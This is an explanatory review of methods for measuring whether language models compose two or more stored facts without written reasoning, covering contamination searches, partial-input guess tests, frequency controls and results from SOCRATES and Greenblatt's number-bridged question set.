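Synthetic text, which developers generate with a language model and then train on, may never appear on the public web. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describe EntiGraph, a method that lists the entities in a document and has a model write new texts about how pairs and triplets of them are related. Because the entities come from one document, a search that included this document would already find them together. If the document is private, though, a proxy corpus contains neither it nor the new texts, which may state the kind of indirect link that a two-hop question tests.

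Yang and colleagues considered it very unlikely that their models had trained on text generated from a database of facts, because such training should have raised the scores without CoT, which were low. This is a good argument for the year questions, but it doesn't apply to the country questions, on which the best models scored above 80%.

The SOCRATES paper speculates that the country scores are high because models often saw facts about countries in combination during training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* lends this some support. It found that training on combined facts about a person helped models answer new two-hop questions, but only about people who had appeared in such text. A search for subject-answer pairs wouldn't detect this kind of exposure. A model could therefore do well on SOCRATES without having seen the answer to any of its questions,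 because it had seen similar combinations of facts about the same entities.

Yang and colleagues put the whole SOCRATES set online, so it may be less reliable for testing models trained since November 2024, whose training data may include the questions and their answers.

### Newer search tools

Tools released since SOCRATES make some of these checks easier. Merullo and colleagues published Batch Search, which counts names in the sequences a model processed during training. It searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names in roughly a day, using 900 processors. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, adapted it to combine the counts for all of an entity's aliases and to include only text the model had seen by a given checkpoint. They studied questions such as which of two countries is larger, but the tool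 would suit two-hop questions too. A page that appears only late in training can't explain a correct answer from an earlier checkpoint, so an experimenter could keep some questions that Yang and colleagues had to discard from their OLMo analysis.

Other tools extend the search to more text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes 46 terabytes, including three snapshots of the web from early 2025, which would bring a proxy corpus closer to the training data of recent models. The system counts a single phrase or retrieves the documents that contain it. To check a pair, an experimenter would have to retrieve every document with one name and look for the other, which is practical only if the first name is rare. The older infini-gram service covers the 3.16 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a much larger open model than OLMo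 7B. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, the service also accepts queries that combine several terms with "and" and "or", so a single query could look for any alias of the subject together with any alias of the answer.

Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) present *SoftMatcha 2*, a search that tolerates changed, added and missing words and takes under 0.3 seconds on 1.4 trillion tokens. They checked 2,564 items from seven widely used tests. An exact search flagged 338, and the tolerant search flagged 36 more, of which 29 were real matches. However, SoftMatcha 2 works word by word and can't match "U.S." with "United States", so experimenters would still need lists of aliases.

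None of these tools gives outsiders access to private training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data, and notes that any company with access to its model's training data could run it. Such a company could also search the data for a question's subject and answer together, and so apply the SOCRATES filter to a closed model without a proxy. Searching for the answer alone would be of little use for a two-hop question, since a one-word answer such as "Dublin" appears in millions of documents.

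## Testing for guesses with part of the question removed

A model can get a two-hop question right by guessing a popular answer, even when it knows both facts and has never seen the subject and answer together. To catch these guesses, experimenters use a partial-input test, in which they delete part of the question, usually the subject's name, and ask again. If the model still gives the right answer, they can't tell whether it composed the facts or guessed when it answered the full question.

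### Which words to delete

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop questions to study where in a model each hop takes place. One is the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", with John Lennon as the bridge and Yoko Ono as the answer. They gave each model two shortened versions of each question. In this example, one version leaves out the song and the other leaves out the word "performer". If a model gave the full question's answer to either version, they removed the question for that model. This removed 10–14% of the questions, depending on the model.

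Yang and colleagues adapted the method for SOCRATES. They shortened only the opening of their question about Johansson and kept its ending, "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of".

| Source | Shortened prompt | What is missing | Shortcut it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biran and colleagues | "The spouse of the performer is" | Subject | Relation-answer shortcut |
| Biran and colleagues | "The spouse of Imagine is" | First relation | Subject-answer shortcut or stored answer |
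| Yang and colleagues | "In the year the person was born, …" | Subject | Relation-answer shortcut |
| Yang and colleagues | "In the year, …" | Subject and first relation | Relation-answer shortcut that needs only the second relation |

Both SOCRATES prompts omit the name, so they can't reveal a direct link between Johansson and the United States. Yang and colleagues relied on their search of training text to remove such links. The prompt "The spouse of Imagine is" can reveal a direct link, but filtering with it may also discard questions that the model answers by composing facts. A song has no spouse, so a model might take "Imagine" to mean its performer and still go through Lennon to reach Ono.

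The exact wording of the shortened prompt can determine whether the test catches a guess. Yang and colleagues give two examples from Qwen 2 72B, an open model. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born (1921). The model correctly answered Albert Einstein, and it also named Einstein when the prompt included only "In the year". When the prompt mentioned "the birth year of the person", it named Arthur Ashkin. The other asks who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Mario Cuenca Sandoval was born (1975). The model gave the right answer, Jack Nicklaus, when the prompt mentioned a person's birth year, but named Tiger Woods when the prompt left that out. Either prompt alone would have missed one of the cases. The Nicklaus answer looks like a guess, because the model went on to write that the year was 1966, when Nicklaus also won.

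Shortened prompts are also strange inputs. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that a model built for whole inputs may respond to the strangeness of a cut one, so its answer is weak evidence of how it handles the whole. For example, Qwen was given an unfinished sentence about the city that hosted Eurovision "in the person's year of birth" and continued it with "the most popular place to be born in the UK", as if writing a news story. It named no city, so the response doesn't show which city it would guess if the sentence contained a real name.

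### Earlier tests with missing paragraphs

The idea comes partly from research on reading comprehension, where the model reads a text containing the facts. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, each with ten paragraphs, and its creators intended the model to combine two of them. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that read each paragraph separately and so couldn't combine them. On F1, a 100-point scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words, it scored 67, close to the best systems of the time.

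One question was about the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs was about an animal, so the model could find the answer, "pygmy chimpanzee", without learning anything about the reserve. Min and colleagues also tested people on 200 questions that linked two paragraphs through a bridge entity. When one of the two paragraphs was withheld, people's score fell only from 87.4 to 82.1. The single-paragraph model still scored 52 when each question was cut to five tokens, starting from its question word.

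*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) reports the same weakness in WikiHop, a dataset that lists possible answers for each question. A model that saw only the question and the list, without the text, chose the right answer 59.7% of the time, more often than one published system that did read the text. Such guessing could work when, for instance, a question asks for someone's employer and only one item on the list is an organisation.

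These experiments show that a model could do well without combining facts, but not that other models did so. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, therefore tested the same model with and without the full text. They removed each of the two necessary paragraphs in turn and kept whichever answer the model was more confident about. XLNet, a 2019 language model, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA with all the paragraphs, but only 17.5 points remained after subtracting what it could also score with one of the necessary paragraphs removed. A much simpler model had about the same remainder, so most of the apparent progress between the two came from better use of shortcuts. To check that unfamiliar inputs weren't distorting the results, the researchers also trained the models briefly on a few shortened examples, and the results barely changed.

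In a reading test, an experimenter can withhold a fact by deleting the paragraph that states it. Because the experimenter can't do this with a fact stored in the model's weights, the nearest substitute is to delete part of the question.

### How the guessable-case rule works

In the earlier worked example, a model knew both facts in 600 chains and answered 150 of the two-hop questions correctly, a raw rate of 25%. Suppose it also gives 60 of those 150 answers when the subject is missing. Another 10 are unusable because of how the model wrote its answer. Yang and colleagues would exclude all 70:

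latent composability = (150 − 60 − 10) ÷ (600 − 60 − 10) = 80 ÷ 530 ≈ 15%.

This rule is biased because it drops a guessable case only when the model also answered the full question correctly. If the model gets the shortened prompt right but the full question wrong, the case stays in and counts as a failure.

The bias can be large when one answer is common. Suppose another model composes the facts in half of its 600 known chains. In 200 of the 600, the right answer is the one it gives when the subject is missing. It composes 100 of those 200, and the rule drops them. In the other 100 it retrieves, say, the wrong birth year and answers with the wrong country, so these cases stay in as failures. It composes 200 of the remaining 400 chains, so its score is 200 ÷ 500 = 40% instead of the true 50%. If it had given its usual guess whenever composition failed, it would have answered all 200 guessable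 questions correctly. The rule would then have dropped all 200, giving the right figure of 200 ÷ 400 = 50%.

Biran and colleagues avoided this bias by removing guessable questions before looking at the answers to the full questions. In the example, this would give 50% in both situations, but it leaves fewer questions to test.

Neither method recovers answers that the model could have guessed but actually composed. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied this problem in a task where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They chose examples that simpler models could label from superficial clues, often in the second sentence alone, and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. A model that saw both sentences gave the new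 label 75–90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the eighth. So it usually used the first sentence even when it didn't need to. Similarly, a model that names the United States when the subject is missing may still use 1984 as an intermediate step when it sees Johansson's name.

The test can also miss guesses, which would make the score too high. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, used the same two-sentence task. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although the noun would seem useless to a person. The clue appeared only when the model had something from both sentences. A two-hop question could contain a similar clue. A first name that was fashionable in the 1920s suggests a decade, and so a short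 list of likely Nobel laureates. Both SOCRATES prompts delete the name, so the experimenter would miss a guess made this way and count it as composition.

### Other ways to correct for guessing

An experimenter can also measure how often the model guesses correctly across all known chains, including those where it got the full question wrong. In the first worked example, suppose that setting aside the 10 unusable cases leaves 590 chains, with 140 correct answers. With the subject missing, the model is right on 72 of the 590: the 60 guessable cases already counted, and 12 where it got the full question wrong. The possible corrections then give these results:

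| Method | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for guesses | 140 ÷ 590 | 23.7% |
| Drop guessable cases only if the full answer was right | 80 ÷ 530 | 15.1% |
| Drop all guessable cases | 80 ÷ 518 | 15.4% |
| Count guessable successes as failures | 80 ÷ 590 | 13.6% |
| Subtract the measured guess rate | (140 − 72) ÷ (590 − 72) | 13.1% |

Trivedi and colleagues used the equivalent of the fourth method, comparing scores question by question. The last method is the usual correction for multiple-choice tests. It assumes that the model makes its usual guess whenever it fails to compose the facts. This isn't true of the 12 extra cases, so the result is slightly too low. The method also gives only an overall rate, so it doesn't identify which answers to study further.

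The corrections give similar figures in this example. The larger uncertainty is whether the model composed or guessed the 60 guessable answers. If it guessed all of them, it composed 80 of the 590 chains, or 13.6%. If it composed all of them, the figure is 23.7%. No calculation based on the same answers can narrow this range.

When questions are hard to guess, there is less guessing to correct for. If the right answers are spread evenly over 100 names, a model that always gives the same name scores 1%. If one name is right 30% of the time, a model that always gives that name scores 30%, however long the list. Questions about the Nobel Prize in Literature are therefore harder to guess than questions about the Masters, which Nicklaus won six times. The number of possible answers matters less than how evenly they are spread and how plausible they are. When Chen and Durrett added more randomly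 chosen wrong options to a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA, every model's score fell, but the model that read no text still did about as well as the two that did.

### Removing the evidence for each hop

When the facts are in the prompt, an experimenter can remove the evidence for one hop at a time and leave the question intact. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) used this method to check whether models need every fact in a chain. It took the questions that a model answered correctly with the full text and measured how often removing the evidence for one hop made the model fail. A two-hop question scores 50% if the model fails without the first fact but succeeds without the second. The Behavioral Necessity Rate is the average score over all the questions.

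For three current models, the average rate was only 16.6% on HotpotQA, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue, another multi-hop set. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text hardly affected accuracy, so the failures came from losing the evidence. The low rates don't prove that the models were guessing, because a model may remember the missing fact from training and combine it correctly with the facts in the text.

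Tao and colleagues rebuilt the questions to block both recall and guessing. They replaced the real entities with invented ones and added competing chains that led to wrong answers. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript displayed at Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote one displayed at West Museum. A model that looks only for a museum cannot choose between them.

Automated structural checks then tested for missing facts, changes to the original text and evidence in the wrong place. A separate review checked the meaning for ambiguous references and unintended correct answers. Tao and colleagues fixed the set of questions before running the deletion tests, so their selection, unlike the guessable-case rule, didn't depend on how models answered the questions.

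Rebuilding 790 MuSiQue questions raised the average necessity rate from 27.4% to 94.4%, and the models still answered 68.5–83.5% of the questions correctly. In a smaller test on 73 questions, using invented entities and rewriting the evidence raised the rate from 23.3% to 57.9%, and then adding the competing chains raised it to 91.3%. Recall and guessing therefore both seem to have helped models on the original questions.

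The researchers also wrote 216 questions about invented chains hidden in long documents, with prompts of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. They modelled the style of the questions on LongBench v2, an existing long-context test. The multiple-choice scores of 16 models ranged from 58.3% to 72.2% on the original LongBench v2 questions, a spread of 13.9 percentage points, and from 35.2% to 94.4% on the new questions, a spread of 59.2 points. When the models had to write their own answers to the new questions, the spread was 56.5 points.

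A wide spread of scores shows that the questions separate strong models from weak ones, but questions can do that without requiring composition. The deletion tests are better evidence that the models needed each fact. Three models had necessity rates of 96.5–98.1% on the long-document questions, although they had answered only 27–41% of those questions correctly. These rates don't show that a model can compose facts latently, because the facts were in the prompt and the models ran at their highest reasoning settings.

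## Accounting for how often facts appear in training data

Even after an experimenter removes questions that can be guessed or whose facts appear together in a document, the remaining questions differ in how often their facts appear in training text. This matters most when comparing groups of questions, such as those whose bridge entity is a country and those whose bridge entity is a year. If the facts in one group appear more often, a model can score higher on that group without being any better at combining that kind of fact.

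### Why frequency matters even for known facts

A model can store two facts but recall one much less reliably than the other. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from heavily visited and rarely visited Wikipedia pages. In 10 of 13 models, popular facts had a larger advantage in recall (the share of stored facts that the model could produce) than in storage. Two-hop questions make retrieval harder because the model needs the bridge entity early. In *ShadowBench* (2026), which refers to entities indirectly instead of naming them, frontier models did better on popular entities than on rare ones in every category.

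Frequency also affects guessing. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models lean towards popular answers in multiple-choice tests. In the Qwen2.5 family, this bias did not shrink as models grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, although accuracy rose.

Keeping only questions whose individual facts the model knows also favors famous entities, perhaps more for one type of question than for another. A model can often infer an obscure person's country of birth from their language or career, but it can rarely infer the exact year of birth. The year questions that remain may therefore involve more famous people than the country questions, but less familiar second facts, such as who won a prize in 1954. A single popularity score for each question would hide such opposite differences.

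### The performance gap between common and rare terms

An early measurement of these effects used arithmetic. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J and two smaller models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI had published the models' training data, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text called the Pile. The researchers counted how often each whole number of fewer than seven digits appeared in the Pile, and how often numbers appeared within five words of each other.

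For each number, such as 23, they averaged the model's accuracy over all the problems that began with it. They then ranked the numbers by frequency and calculated

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems and 88.2% of addition problems right. It was more accurate on problems with numbers that were common in the training data than on those with rare numbers, by 77.6 percentage points for multiplication and 16.8 for addition, though even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times. The gaps grew to 89.9 and 21.9 points when the researchers ranked problems by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer.

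Razeghi and colleagues did not claim that frequency caused these gaps. Common numbers include small and round ones, such as 2 and 10, which are easier to multiply by, regardless of how often they appear. The gap also disappeared on one very easy task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

They suggested that a gap of zero may be necessary for claiming that a model reasons, but this is too strict for two-hop questions. Suppose a model combines facts perfectly but retrieves each common fact 95% of the time and each rare fact 70% of the time. If the retrievals are independent, it will correctly answer about 90% of common questions (0.95 × 0.95) and 49% of rare ones (0.7 × 0.7), a gap of about 41 points.

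Later work found large frequency effects for facts too. The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia correctly answered 7.4% of one set of single-hop questions, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together.

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) kept each fact constant and changed only the order of the names. For example, it asked whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, and then whether Raul has a sibling named Diego. When one spouse was famous and the other appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the training data, OLMo2-32B confirmed 70.9% of marriages with the famous name first and 45.0% with it second. When both names appeared at least 100,000 times, the order made no significant difference. However, every statement was true, so a tendency to say "yes" when the famous name comes first could produce the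 same pattern without better recall.

### How frequency shapes stored relations

Frequency may also affect how a model stores a relation. Merullo and colleagues looked for one fixed calculation per relation. They tested each calculation by using it to edit the model's internal representation of a subject, for instance to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and answers appeared together, and less strongly with how often the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59) appeared at all. An experimenter therefore needs to count pairs as well as single entities.

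Of the five relations the researchers highlighted, a country's largest city and its currency had the highest success rates at the end of training. A relation stored in this regular form might be easier to apply to a bridge that the model has inferred rather than read, but Merullo and colleagues did not test two-hop questions. Models can also answer questions about a relation without storing it in this form. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although edits worked only 44% of the time and each star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

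Researchers can use the same link between frequency and structure to roughly estimate counts in private training data. Merullo and colleagues trained an estimator on OLMo 7B and applied it to GPT-J as if GPT-J's data were unknown. Its estimate of how often an answer appeared was within a factor of ten of the truth 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Estimates of pair counts were less useful. They scored 76% on GPT-J, compared with 57% for guessing the average, but only 68% compared with 67% when the researchers trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo. The method requires access to a model's internal states, so it can't be used on models such as GPT-4o.

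When a model's training data isn't public, an experimenter has to use counts from public text. For common entities, this is less risky than it seems. He and colleagues found similar effects of name order in Llama and Qwen models using counts from Dolma, although they didn't know whether the models had trained on it. Wikipedia popularity is another substitute, but *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it becomes unreliable for rare entities.

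### Three ways to control for frequency

Let n(x) be the number of training documents that mention x, and n(x, y) the number that mention both x and y. A two-hop question has six relevant counts: n(e1), n(e2), n(e3), n(e1, e2), n(e2, e3) and n(e1, e3). A filter like the one used for SOCRATES ensures that n(e1, e3) is zero, which leaves five counts to control.

**Matching.** The experimenter pairs each country question with a year question that has similar counts. One possible rule is that no count may differ by more than a factor of two:

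|log₂ n(country question) − log₂ n(year question)| ≤ 1 for each of the five counts.

The country advantage is then

(pairs with only the country question right − pairs with only the year question right) ÷ all pairs.

If the model gets only the country question right in 50 of 200 pairs and only the year question right in 30, the advantage for country questions is (50 − 30) ÷ 200 = 10 percentage points. Matching is easy to interpret, but it discards every question without a close partner.

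**Regression.** The experimenter keeps all the questions and fits an equation for p, the probability of a correct answer:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁ log n(e1) + b₂ log n(e2) + b₃ log n(e3) + b₄ log n(e1, e2) + b₅ log n(e2, e3) + c × T.

T is 1 for a country question and 0 for a year question, so c measures the model's advantage on country questions over year questions when the facts appear equally often in the training data. If the two types of question barely overlap in frequency, the estimate of c depends more on the assumed shape of the equation than on the data.

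Chan and colleagues used a similar regression to study how models choose the larger or smaller of two entities. They predicted each choice from the ratio of the entities' counts in the training data, their order in the prompt and the ratio of their true values. At the earliest available checkpoint of OLMo-2 32B, the count ratio was the most important predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller entity, where choosing the more common name is usually wrong.

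**Comparing frequency bands.** The experimenter sorts questions into bands, such as under 1,000 mentions, 1,000 to 10,000, and so on, and compares the two types within each band. The overall advantage is a weighted average:

adjusted advantage = Σ wₛ × (country accuracy in band s − year accuracy in band s),

where the weights wₛ add up to 1. Wide bands leave some difference in frequency uncorrected, while narrow ones may contain too few questions.

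All three methods need accurate counts, so false matches in a name search could leave seemingly matched questions unequal.

### An example in which the advantage reverses

Suppose a model knows both facts needed to answer each of 100 country questions and 100 year questions. Most of the country questions involve facts that are common in the training data, while most of the year questions involve rare ones.

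| Frequency band | Country questions correct | Year questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Rare facts | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| All | 73 of 100 (73%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |

The model seems to do 46 percentage points better on country questions, but it does 10 points better on year questions in both bands. Weighting the bands equally gives adjusted scores of 45% for countries and 55% for years. If the model had instead answered 8 of the common year questions and 9 of the rare ones correctly, the total scores would be 73% for countries and 17% for years, but the two would score the same within each band.

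Reversals like this occur in real data. *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (2026) compared two ways of finding the document that contains the second fact of a multi-hop question: searching with the question itself or with text about the bridge. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, searching with the question seemed clearly better overall, but only because of questions that compare two entities, which made up 48% of the set. Searching with text about the bridge worked better for the question types that require the model to go through a bridge.

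### The gap between country and year questions

GPT-4o scored 84.5% on SOCRATES questions with country bridges and 5.7% on those with year bridges. An explanation for this gap would be useful for other question sets too, because countries are common bridges. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), for example, lists 18,893 cases with a country as the bridge in its own set of two-hop questions.

Greater exposure to facts about countries could explain part of the gap, since Yang and colleagues accepted single-hop pairs whether they shared one document or a million. But frequency could explain the whole gap only if very few year questions were as familiar as the country questions. If GPT-4o answered equally familiar year questions 84.5% of the time and failed all the others, at most 5.7 ÷ 84.5 = 6.7% of the year questions could be that familiar. An experimenter with suitable document counts could check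 whether the share is that low.

Counting is harder for years than for countries, because a year appears on many pages that have nothing to do with the fact in question. If "1954" appears in 10 million of 4.8 billion documents and Linus Pauling in 100,000, they would share about 208 documents by chance alone:

n(e2) × n(e3) ÷ all documents = 10,000,000 × 100,000 ÷ 4,800,000,000 ≈ 208.

The experimenter should therefore compare the observed number of shared documents with this expected number, or check how many of the documents state that Pauling won the chemistry prize that year.

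The number of possible bridges could also matter. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Peng and colleagues that composition is harder when relations have many possible values, though the proof covers only single-layer models. Years could effectively have more values than countries if people in the training text are concentrated in a few countries and spread more evenly over years. A simple count wouldn't show this, because Chan and colleagues list 215 countries and territories, and there have been fewer than 130 years since the first Nobel Prizes in 1901. One measure of the effective number of bridges is 1 ÷ Σp², where p is each bridge's share of the subjects. It is about 4 if half the subjects come from one country and 1% from each of 50 others, and 100 if the subjects are spread equally over 100 years. An experimenter could test this explanation by adding other kinds of bridge, such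 as birth months or US states, and checking whether accuracy falls as the effective number rises among questions with matched counts.

Models may also have often seen facts about countries used together, as Yang and colleagues suggest. An experimenter could count documents that mention an answer alongside other subjects with the same bridge, such as documents that mention Cambodia's anthem and a Cambodian university other than the one in the question. If seeing these facts together helps, accuracy should rise with this count even when the other counts are equal.

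*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* gives some reason to distinguish how often facts appear together from how often each appears. Its small model trained on extra texts that combined facts about certain people. Two-hop accuracy for these people was 2% when the texts named the bridge, but 54% when they left it unstated, as the test questions do. Neither adding text about these people nor putting their facts side by side was therefore enough to produce the higher accuracy.

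No published study appears to have compared country and year bridges at matched frequencies, and Yang and colleagues call their explanation an untested hypothesis. SOCRATES would be a poor basis for the comparison, because most of its few country questions ask for a national anthem and none of its year questions do. Even if the frequencies matched perfectly, it would be unclear whether the bridge or the kind of answer made the difference. A better dataset would use both kinds of bridge in questions that ask for the same kind of answer, such as a city.

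### When frequency is part of the cause

Frequency may be one of the reasons a model can compose facts at all, rather than just a distortion to remove by matching. Suppose models store common relations in a more regular form, which lets them apply a relation to an unstated bridge. Their advantage on country questions would then be a real difference in composition. Matching would remove that advantage, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that models are no better at composing facts about countries.

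The matched score shows whether countries have an advantage that familiarity doesn't explain. The raw score, once shortcuts are excluded, shows how well the model combines the facts it has, which is more useful for judging what it can do without writing out its reasoning. Matched questions may also be unusual, such as those joining an obscure country to a little-known anthem, so their scores may not apply to more typical questions.

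An experimenter can test whether frequency is a cause by changing it during training. Chan and colleagues did this for their comparison task, using models with 163 million parameters. When they made all countries appear about equally often, the models relied less on frequency early in training and learned to compare countries sooner. But they had to select different text to even out the counts, which could mean fewer pages about US politics and more about tropical fruit in Madagascar. They acknowledge that such changes in subject matter may also have affected the results.

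## Recent models tested on real facts without written reasoning

Yang and colleagues searched public text to remove questions with stored answers. Greenblatt's dataset, released in January 2026, instead joins facts so unrelated that people have little reason to write the combined answer down.

### Joining facts through numbers

Most chains in the dataset start with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a famous person's age at death, a US state's number of seats in the House of Representatives, or a piece of trivia like how many plays Shakespeare wrote. The next question uses that number to ask which element has that atomic number, which state joined the union in that position, or who won an Oscar, a Nobel Prize or the Miss America title that many years after 1900. Longer chains continue with questions about the state's motto, flower or number of counties,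 or the day or year of the winner's birth.

One two-hop question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. In one three-hop question, the model must give the motto of the state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the atomic number of selenium. Selenium is element 34, Kansas was the 34th state, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera". Gemini 3 Pro answered this question correctly.

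Numbers make good bridges because they connect otherwise unrelated subjects and answers. A model that simply gave the element most associated with Tesla would be more likely to answer "copper" than "radon". Greenblatt also chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%, and tried to keep the intermediate values equally varied.

Some of the two-hop questions are weaker evidence of composition because they state the number outright, such as one that asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union. An encyclopedia page about West Virginia may well mention both its place in the order and its motto, so a model could have stored the answer. A search like the one behind SOCRATES would probably have removed the question. Greenblatt tried to exclude phrases such as "17th US president", which a model can treat as a name, but phrases like "35th state" may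 work similarly for some states. The overall two-hop score combines these questions with stronger ones like the Tesla question.

To check the dataset, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 about each possible single hop, and it answered 99.7% correctly. When it could reason in writing, it got 96.8% of the full questions right, and its mistakes seemed to be real errors rather than faults in the answer key. These checks cover only one model, and the other models' scores include any questions whose facts they didn't know. That probably matters little for the main findings. A model that knew only 85% of the facts would still know both facts for about 72% of two-hop questions (0.85 × 0.85), so missing knowledge alone couldn't explain a score of 10%.

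### Results by number of hops

Greenblatt tested the models with and without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300).

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions with the prompt format that worked best for it. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

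Guessing explains little of Gemini's two-hop score. If Gemini had guessed whenever it failed to compose the facts, and 5% of those guesses were right, its corrected score would be (60 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5), or about 58%. The same correction lowers GPT-4's two-hop score to about 5% and Opus 4's three-hop score to about 2%, so the evidence that those models composed the facts is much weaker.

Adding a third hop cut Gemini's score with filler by a little under half. The same proportional drop from a fourth hop would have left a score of about 19%, but Gemini scored near chance. This suggests that it had too few layers to do all the lookups, rather than that it loses a fixed share of questions at each hop. However, the four-hop questions also use a different mix of facts, which may be harder to retrieve.

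The choice of facts affects the gap between models as well as their scores. Greenblatt made an easier two-hop set by dropping the questions about state legislatures and keeping only those that ended in a state or an element. With filler, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, so Gemini's lead shrank from 29 percentage points to 1. Greenblatt suggested, with low confidence, that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the easier set leaves out. The change removed whole types of question, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using better-known facts.

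### Adding facts and chaining them

Greenblatt also tested a January 2023 prediction by the researcher Leo Gao that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without CoT. Gao proposed two test questions. The easier one is to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one is to add Euler's age at death to the number of faces on a cube and name the element with that atomic number. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, while Opus 4.5 was wrong every time.

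Larger sets of similar questions gave the same pattern. Opus 4.5 added two facts correctly 85.7% of the time, but only 7.3% of its answers were correct when it also had to name the element corresponding to the sum. Gemini fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. A model can retrieve two numbers at the same time and then add them, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. Opus 4.5 could therefore combine facts without writing anything down, but it usually failed to use the result for another lookup. A test that only counts the facts in a question would miss this difference.

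### What filler and repetition do

Filler gives a model more positions where it can look up facts, but no extra layers. It therefore can't help a model that stores the second fact only in layers below those that store the first.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, scored the same on common question-answering and mathematics tests with or without filler. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that newer models do benefit. On 907 mostly easy mathematics competition problems, filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, while GPT-4 stayed at about 17%. Stating the problem five times instead of once also raised Opus 4.5's score to 51%.

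Repeating the question may also help because a model processes text from left to right. When it first reads "What element has atomic number", it hasn't yet seen Tesla's name. When it reads those words again in the second copy, it can use the whole question.

Greenblatt told the model in the prompt that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem, so the gain might have come from this encouragement. When Greenblatt announced filler but left it out, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, almost the same as with neither the announcement nor the filler. With filler but no announcement, it scored 50.4%, so the filler itself produced most of the gain.

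It is less clear whether the model uses the filler to work on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on multiplication, longer arithmetic problems and counting the variables in a piece of code. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but the effect varied with the model, the task and the type of filler. For Qwen3-235B, an open model, the fillers that lowered multiplication accuracy most when the prompt had no worked examples raised it most when the prompt had ten.

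The researchers also blocked the filler positions from using any earlier text, including the question, so Qwen couldn't work on the problem at those positions. It still improved on multiplication without worked examples. The researchers suggest that filler may have helped by changing how the model spread its attention over the prompt. None of their three tasks required chaining facts, so it remains unknown how much of Opus 4's rise from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions came from extra lookups.

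### Confounds in testing commercial models

Greenblatt thought it unlikely that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated Gemini's scores, partly because the four-hop scores were low and partly because raising the 20-token limit on replies made little difference. A model that was secretly reasoning should have scored higher with more tokens.

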